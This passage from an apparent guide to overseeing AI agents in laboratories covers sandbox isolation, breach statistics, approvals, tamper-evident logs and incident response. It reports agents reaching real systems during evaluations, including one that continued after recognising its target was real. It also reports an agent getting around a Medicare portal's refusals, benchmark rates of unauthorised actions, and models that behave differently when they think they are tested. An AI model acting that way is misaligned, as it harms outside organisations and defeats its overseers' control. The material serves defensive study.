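Similar methods can apply to physical limits. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes VERID, a system that encodes container volumes, clearances, maximum mixing speeds and chemical compatibility as conditions that must always hold (invariants). It checks each planned run against them in a digital twin, a software model of the laboratory, before the equipment starts. If a technician has put a smaller tube in the rack without updating the software, a run that overflows the tube will still pass the check.

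*Safe-SDL* also acknowledges that the mathematical guarantee behind its safety filter assumes continuous observation and control of the equipment, which a working laboratory does not provide. Laboratory software sends separate commands that take time to finish, and conditions can drift before the software receives confirmation. The simulation and monitoring steps in *Safe-SDL* are meant to deal with this, but they are engineering measures that the proof does not cover.

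### When an isolated test was not isolated

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows why a group has to test whether its systems are isolated, including the ones it uses for testing. Anthropic was measuring its Claude models' hacking skills in environments that were supposed to be closed. Each model's prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. Some machines did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the environments, and neither company knew.

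Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when it checked its records after a similar disclosure by OpenAI. The two organisations it had reached by the time it published had not noticed anything.

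Monitoring the models' behavior would have been a poor way to find the open connection. With only six such runs in 141,006, a random sample of 300 transcripts would have had a 1.3 percent chance of including any of them. An ordinary program on an affected machine could have found the connection within seconds by trying to contact an outside server. Anthropic accepts that validating every internet path beforehand would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

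A laboratory can run such a program inside the agent's sandbox after every change to the settings. The program should try to connect to an outside server that the laboratory owns, and then to the scheduler, the instrument's computer, the hospital's network and the supplier's website. Every attempt should fail. The laboratory should also run the program from a computer that has access, as a positive control, since a connection can also fail because the server at the other end is down.

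Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the models' tendency to act as their developers intend. The open connection was the companies' mistake. But one model recognised that it was attacking a real system and continued, so the company's instructions and training did not make up for the missing barrier.

### What 300 clean runs prove

Groups often want to support their limits with a record of runs in which nothing went wrong. If each run independently has a probability *p* of a breach, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

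upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 clean runs this gives 0.99 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer. The true rate could be zero, but the test cannot distinguish zero from one breach in every few hundred runs.

A bound of 1 percent isn't very reassuring for an agent in daily use. Even if the true probability were only 0.1 percent per run, the chance of at least one breach in 5,000 runs would be:

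1 − 0.999^5000 = 99.3 percent

An agent with that flaw would also have a 74 percent chance of passing the 300-run test. To be 95 percent confident that 5,000 runs carry no more than a 5 percent chance of a breach, the group would need about 292,000 clean test runs. Few laboratories could do that many. It is much easier to remove the agent's route to the robot and test that the route is gone.

These figures also don't show which part of the system prevented a breach. Suppose that in those 300 runs the agent attempted a forbidden action only three times, and the policy check blocked all three. The check was then tested only three times, and the same formula gives an upper bound of 63 percent on its failure rate. If the agent never attempted anything forbidden, the runs provide no evidence about the check, and a new model or an unusual task could lead the agent to start making attempts.

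A check that has never been triggered, such as the list of approved methods in the Toronto campaign, has not been tested. The group should count attempts to exceed a limit and refusals separately from breaches, and use scripted requests to test any check that the agent has not triggered.

### Repeated trials and models that recognise tests

The calculation for 300 runs assumes that the runs are independent, but repeats of one task usually are not. In *HealthCraft* (2026), a test environment for emergency medicine, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 24.8 percent of single trials. If all tasks were equally hard and the trials independent, it would have passed three out of three trials on about 1.5 percent of tasks (0.248³). It did so on 13.8 percent, because its successes were concentrated in certain tasks.

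Breaches can cluster in the same way. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 scenarios with ten repeats each. If the repeats of a scenario always turn out alike, the group really has 30 trials, and the upper bound rises from 1 percent to 9.5 percent. For partial clustering, statisticians use an approximate correction:

effective number of trials = total trials ÷ (1 + (repeats − 1) × correlation)

*HealthCraft*'s pass rates imply a correlation of about 0.57 between repeats. At that correlation, 300 runs give about as much information as 49 independent ones, and the upper bound is about 6 percent. This estimate is rough because breaches may cluster more or less strongly than correct answers, but it suggests that a group should use its testing budget for new scenarios instead of more repeats.

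No such correction exists for a model that behaves differently because it believes it is in a test. The three models in Anthropic's incidents reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs but did not stop. Claude Mythos 5 suspected it but then concluded that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison, so the incidents are weak evidence that newer models behave better.

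Whether a model treats a task as a test or as real work can distort the results in either direction. A model that recognises a test may behave more carefully than usual, so the group underestimates the risk. One that has learned to treat everything as a simulation may be careless when it is connected to a real robot. Making test tasks resemble ordinary work reduces the difference between behaviour in tests and in use. The group should also describe the permitted systems accurately in the prompt. Anthropic thinks a clear account of what was in scope would probably have kept its models off the internet. Scripted tests of the policy check avoid the problem, because the check doesn't depend on how a model interprets the task.

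### Do agents stay within their permissions?

Recent benchmarks suggest that the checks will find many violations. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions, and from variations on those cases. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum without posting there, but the agent publishes the user's sensitive code in a reply. Four models, each tested at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, completed 6,864 runs and did something unauthorised in 19.2 percent of them. The rate ranged from 10.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 percent for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in the same harness.

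More reasoning did not help overall. The rate of overstepping was 19.3 percent at low effort and 19.1 percent at high effort. The models also overstepped when there was no attacker. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, one version contained planted text that ordered the forbidden action or misrepresented the agent's authority, while the other had only ordinary pressures from a user's instructions, files or messages. All four models overstepped more often under ordinary pressure, though for GLM 5.3 the difference could be due to chance.

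| Model | Unauthorised action with planted text | Unauthorised action under ordinary pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.7% | 18.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.2% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.5% | 21.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.9% | 28.7% |

A laboratory that tests only for attacks would miss much of the risk. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for agents that did not. This is a correlation, and the tasks on which agents consulted the user may have differed from the others.

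Zhang and colleagues deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible, so their benchmark measures how agents behave, not how well limits are enforced. It counts only the unauthorised actions specified for each task, so an agent could do something else it shouldn't and still score as compliant. The tasks have a five-minute deadline and cover ten domains, including healthcare but not laboratory work.

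The Authorization Drift Benchmark produced much higher rates. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 648 tasks, each with a slower permitted path and a tempting unauthorised shortcut. The most capable models exceeded their authority in 43 to 61 percent of runs, most often by collecting data they didn't need. Claude Sonnet 4.6, since succeeded by Sonnet 5, completed 92 percent of tasks and exceeded its authority in 57 percent of runs.

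Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest violation rate, 2.9 percent, but it completed only 27 percent of the tasks, and a model that does very little rarely breaks a rule. Cao and colleagues therefore also report how often each model completed the task without overstepping. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 40 percent of the time and Llama 4 Maverick 25 percent. Laboratories should look at both figures before choosing a model for its low violation rate.

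Among the 13 models in the drift benchmark, more capable models tended to overstep more, whereas Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between task completion and unauthorised action. The most likely explanation is that the drift benchmark included weak models, which overstep less because they rarely attempt much, while Zhang and colleagues tested only fairly capable ones.

Cao and colleagues describe their benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary use. They kept a task only if a shortcut appeared in at least two of eight trial runs by two models. One of those models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, later had the highest rate of overstepping, which the selection may have inflated. Human auditors judged the permitted path feasible in only 70 percent of the 20 tasks they checked. In 86 percent of the analysed tasks, though, at least one model finished without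 overstepping, so the shortcuts were usually avoidable.

### What laboratory safety benchmarks measure

Neither permission benchmark covers experiments. *SciHazard* (2026) notes that research on agent safety has focused on misuse in everyday computing, such as deleting files or sending phishing emails, and has mostly neglected scientific hazards. Laboratory safety benchmarks cover those hazards but generally test what a model knows or plans.

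LabSafety Bench (2024) contains 3,128 items on laboratory safety in text and images. *Safe-SDL* cites it as evidence that language models make significant safety errors. In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) noted that LabSafety Bench tests neither robots nor the refusal of unsafe instructions, and designed a benchmark that includes both. They photographed a workbench, a fume hood and a sink with cameras on a robot, then wrote 164 tasks. Models answered multiple-choice questions about the scenes and, in a separate test, identified the hazards, explained the risks and planned a safe response in their own words. For dangerous tasks, a correct plan could be to stop and call a person.

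GPT-5.2 answered 76.4 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but its safety score on the open questions was 53.7. Gemini 3 Pro scored 77.1 and 52.6, and people scored 92.0 and 87.3. A model can evidently pick the right answer from a list much more easily than it can identify a hazard without one, which is what a robot in a laboratory has to do. Both developers have released newer models since Sun and colleagues published these results in March, so the gap with people may have narrowed.

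LABSHIELD grades answers and plans, not the actions of a robot handling samples. It is based largely on US workplace rules for hazardous chemicals, so its scores may not carry over to infectious material. It also does not test whether a model stays within its authority, so a model could earn full marks for a safe plan to heat a flask in an experiment that nobody had approved. The scores are still useful for rejecting a model that overlooks hazards.

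## Approvals, records and changes once the agent is in use

Test results apply to the system as it was when tested. Once the agent is in use, people approve its requests, connect new tools and replace its model, and each of these can change what the agent does without anyone editing the policy.

### What a valid approval contains

Suppose a laboratory down the corridor from the heart muscle group lets its agent submit liquid-handler runs if a scientist approves each one. One Thursday afternoon the agent asks to dilute 96 samples, and somebody replies "looks good" in the group chat. That isn't a valid approval, because nobody can tell later whether that person had the right to give it or which version of the job they had read. A valid approval has five parts:

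- a named person with the authority to approve this kind of action;
- the exact action, or the exact limits;
- the evidence that the person saw;
- an expiry time;
- a way to revoke it.

The approver's name should come from their own login, which the agent must not be able to use. Seniority alone does not entitle someone to approve, since a head of department may have no authority over an experiment that the biosafety committee approved under someone else's name.

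Software can tie the approval to the job by recording a hash of the approved file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The scheduler computes the hash again before the run and refuses the job if the two hashes differ. Without this check, an agent could correct a small mistake after the scientist had read the file, and the robot would carry out a version that nobody approved.

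The agent's summary is poor evidence because it may repeat the agent's mistake. Ordinary software should read the volumes and samples directly from the job file and list what has changed since the last approved run. The laboratory should keep a copy of what the scientist saw. Without it, nobody can tell after an accident whether the scientist missed a wrong volume or was never shown it.

An approval's expiry time depends partly on the material, because cells that are ready on Thursday may have overgrown by Monday. Revoking an approval works only if the scheduler checks the approval when the run starts, not just when the job joins the queue. The system should treat an unanswered approval request as a refusal.

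### Approving each action or setting limits in advance

Wang and colleagues found that 15 of the 21 production agent systems they reviewed ask people to approve individual operations, and at least ten of those also let people set limits in advance. Approving each action lets a person notice problems nobody thought to set a limit for, but it takes a lot of attention. Wang and colleagues report that one coding task, such as reorganising a program's login code, can trigger dozens of requests. A scientist with half an hour a day for reviews can spend ten minutes on each of three jobs, but only 30 seconds on each of 60.

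Limits set in advance need careful review only once, but a mistake in them affects every run. If a scientist enters a limit of 50 microlitres instead of 5, the agent can use ten times the intended amount of each sample all night without exceeding its authority.

Most laboratories will probably need both campaign limits and approval of individual actions. Campaign limits suit repeated measurements that use little material. A person should approve each action that uses the last of a sample, sends something outside the laboratory or could affect a patient. Researchers have proposed software that estimates the risk of each request and sends only the riskier ones to a person, but Wang and colleagues found no production system that used such software. A hand-written list of actions that always need approval is cruder but easier to check.

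### How well people review requests

Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93 percent of permission requests. This figure doesn't show whether users review the requests well. If 5 percent of an agent's requests are bad, a reviewer who refuses exactly those requests and one who refuses 5 percent at random will both approve 95 percent, but the second will catch only about one bad request in 20.

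Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They may have learned to watch the work instead of approving each step, though people who keep using a coding agent may also differ from those who stop.

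Wang and colleagues compare approval requests to browser security warnings, which they say people click through more than 90 percent of the time. That seems high, because *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings and found that people clicked through 70 percent of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections and 33 percent of Firefox's. The browsers had different users, but Firefox also required more clicks to continue, so the design of an approval request may affect how seriously people take it.

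Medical studies can measure over-reliance more directly because the researchers know the right answers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of them wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
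|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion.

The effect was smaller in a study of pathologists, who examine tissue samples. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with a program's advice. The advice improved their estimates overall. The rate of automation bias, in which someone abandoned a correct estimate for the program's wrong one, was 7 percent. Time pressure did not make this more common, but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

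The coding figures are a weak guide to laboratories. Approving requests quickly may be sensible in coding, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file and often learns within seconds whether a change worked. A scientist can't restore a used sample and may wait days for a result. But a reviewer has much more time for each request if a laboratory agent makes only three a day. The medical studies are more relevant because they test expert judgement, but nobody in them was deciding whether an agent had permission to act.

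A laboratory can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by adding requests with known faults, such as a wrong strain or a doubled volume, to their queue. Other software must block these jobs in case a reviewer approves one. If reviewers catch 17 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 85 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 62 to 97 percent. This estimate is imprecise but much more informative than an approval rate. The laboratory can also ask reviewers to write down the volume or strain they expect before they see the agent's proposal, so that they can compare it with their own judgement.

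### A record the agent cannot change

An audit trail lets somebody who was not present reconstruct what happened. For the dilution job, it might contain this entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Dilute 96 samples; job file and its hash; the agent's account; Thursday, 16:10 |
| Rule applied | "Each run needs a scientist's approval" |
| Decision | Held at 16:10, allowed at 16:32 |
| Approver | The scientist's name and login, with a copy of the evidence shown |
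| Result | 95 wells completed, one failed; instrument log attached |
| Versions | Model, harness, tools, policy and reference data |

The versions matter because the same request may give a different result next month. Li and colleagues also want the identity, version and access status of each data source to stay with the evidence an agent retrieves. They mention a tool that is widely used to study how tumours escape the immune system. Its original web server has since closed, so a record of only the tool's name would not help anyone repeat an analysis that used it.

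Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2*, an opinion article, recommends logging the agent's original objective, each revision of its plan, its requests for more access, and people's approvals, refusals and overrides. These entries help because a series of harmless steps can lead to an unsafe result. The article also suggests keeping the agent's stated reasons. These can help an investigator, but they are the agent's own account and may be wrong.

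The harness or policy check should write the log, using an account that the agent cannot access, because even an agent that isn't deceptive can destroy evidence. If asked to free disk space, it may delete the largest old files it finds, which could well be logs. The software should record each decision before the action starts, so that a crash doesn't erase the record of the attempt, and add the result afterwards. If it cannot write to the log, it should refuse the action.

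A chain of hashes makes later changes visible. Each entry's hash covers both its own contents and the previous hash:

*hₙ* = hash(entry *n*, *hₙ₋₁*)

If someone changes entry 40, its hash and all later hashes no longer match. Anyone who controls the whole file could recompute them, so the laboratory should send the latest hash to a separate system every day.

The log can expose patients because it includes the agent's searches for rare variants. Homeland Security Newswire therefore recommends limits on who can read monitoring data and how long organisations keep it. Somebody also has to review the log, and checking refusals, overrides and new recipients weekly would take much less time than reading everything.

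### When 21 CFR Part 11 applies

Part 11 of title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations sets conditions for electronic records and signatures that other FDA rules require, or that a company submits to the FDA under the laws it administers. It can cover the records of a clinical trial, a drug factory or a safety study that supports an application for approval. It usually doesn't cover ordinary academic research, so the heart group probably doesn't have to comply unless its data become part of such a study.

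Where it applies, Part 11 requires computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails that record when people create, change or delete records. A change must not hide the earlier information, and the organisation must keep the trail at least as long as the record. The organisation must also validate its systems, limit access to authorised people and control changes to the system's documentation.

An electronic signature must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. It must belong to one person, and the system must link it to its record so that nobody can copy the signature to another record by ordinary means. Signatures that don't use biometrics need at least two components, such as a user name and password. An agent that clicks "approve" with a scientist's saved password therefore produces an invalid signature, even if the scientist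 would have agreed.

FDA said in 2003 guidance that it would use discretion in enforcing some of these requirements, including those on validation and audit trails. The duties in the underlying rules still apply, and a laboratory that relies on this discretion should consult its quality staff.

### Changes that require new tests

| Change | What could go wrong | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
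| New model | It may attempt actions that the old one never tried | Ordinary tasks with tempting shortcuts, and every check the old model never triggered |
| New tool | It may combine with an existing tool to reach a forbidden system | The new tool alone and with each existing one |
| New credential | It may give more access than its name suggests | Every forbidden system, using that credential |
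| New data source | It may contain names or planted instructions | Output checks, with synthetic names and hostile text |
| New purpose | The old limits may be the wrong ones | The inventory, legal classification and rules, then the whole test suite |

The group should keep the model at a fixed version if the supplier allows it, and otherwise ask for notice of changes. Software can also compare the running configuration with the approved one each night. NCSC's *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI*, general security advice from New Zealand's government, recommends detecting configuration drift automatically. A nightly comparison would have caught the injection limit that changed outside the approval step in Toronto, provided the approved copy was stored elsewhere.

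Small permissions can add up to give an agent a new purpose that nobody chose. Suppose a hospital nurse joins the heart project in January, and the group adds her to the mailing list. In February the agent gets access to the clinic's calendar to arrange meetings. In March it receives the key that identifies three participants, because the investigator wants to return their results. In April it gets permission to save drafts in the hospital record so that the nurse has less to type. Each request looks like a minor convenience, but by May the agent can interpret a participant's genes, identify that person, and put a recommendation in front of their doctor, which makes it a clinical agent.

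Permission to reserve time on the robot, replace consumables costing less than $50 and save files in the instrument's folder could together be enough for an agent to supply and start an experiment.

Reviewers miss the gradual growth of an agent's permissions because they compare each request with last month's permissions. They should compare the full set with the agent's original purpose. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more, which a reviewer who looks only at the new tool will not examine. Whenever the group adds a permission, it should map every route by which the agent's data could reach a patient or an instrument. It should also remove each permission when the task that needed it ends.

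### How long the Medicare portal breach went unreported

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on an Australian website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of OpenAI's evaluation of an unreleased model, so this was not a biology deployment. The case is useful because the Australian government released documents that show how long each stage took after the breach.

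| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent gains access |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the website has a weakness |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach |

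Most of these dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which also reports that the prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learned of the incident nine days after the email.

The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and described the information involved as aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The defence minister, Richard Marles, said that the portal held no individual claims or medical histories, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, objected that the agent had found a way around the website's refusals.

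Neither organisation noticed the incident at the time. OpenAI found it about eight weeks later, in a review of past runs that it began after its agents attacked the software company Hugging Face. Albanese said investigators would also examine why the government's systems had missed it. The owner of an outside database may not notice what a laboratory's agent does there, so the laboratory can have its own software send an alert when a system refuses an agent's request and the agent then reaches that system by another route.

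OpenAI took another four weeks to tell the government, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long' to reveal agents*. Although a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time, the agency could have started its own investigation with incomplete information. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accepted this when he apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), and promised immediate notification and regular updates in future.

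The email also went to a mailbox for security reports from the public, where it waited about a day and a half. A laboratory can avoid this delay by keeping a named contact and phone number for each outside system its agent uses.

At the time of the breach, the company could choose whether to notify. The Australian government has since said it will require AI companies to report such incidents, as part of legislation planned for 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

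### Responding to a breach

Suppose the heart group discovers on a Monday morning that its agent started a liquid-handler run at 2 a.m. and emailed findings about three participants to an outside clinic. The response has six steps:

1. *Revoke access.* Disable the agent's account, cancel its tokens and remove its jobs from every queue. Someone must be able to do this at night and at weekends.
2. *Make running equipment safe.* A person who knows the instrument decides whether to stop the run or let it finish, and moves living cells to suitable conditions.
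3. *Preserve records.* Copy the logs, the agent's memory, its files and the current settings before anyone restarts or repairs the system.
4. *Trace samples and patients.* Mark every tube and plate the run touched, and withhold any results that depend on them. Ask the clinic who read the email, whether anyone forwarded it, and whether anyone's treatment changed. Ask the hospital to identify the participants.
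5. *Notify.* Tell the lead investigator, the hospital and the ethics board, and the biosafety committee if the run involved work it oversees. Send what is known now and correct it later.
6. *Retest before restoring access.* Repair the fault, add a negative test that reproduces the breach, and run the whole suite again.

The first two steps can conflict. If the agent is controlling an incubator's temperature, disabling its account may leave nobody in control, so a person has to take over at the same moment. If a patient may already be receiving the wrong treatment, someone should call the doctor before anyone copies logs.

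Some notifications have legal deadlines. US privacy rules generally require a hospital to tell the people affected by a breach of patient data within 60 days of discovering it. European data protection law usually allows 72 hours to tell the regulator. The group should find out which deadlines apply before an incident happens, because the investigation will then take up most of its time.

Defence Connect's *AI is ‘rapidly transforming’ cyber security risk, Five Eyes agencies warn* reports that security agencies in five allied countries advise organisations to test their response plans in advance and contain incidents quickly. The heart group could test its own plan with a plate of water and three invented patients, to check whether the person on call knows how to disable the account and whether the clinic's telephone number still works.

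When the group restores access, it should begin with the permissions unrelated to the breach. The agent can go back to searching papers that week, but it should not send email again until someone has explained how the message got past the recipient list.
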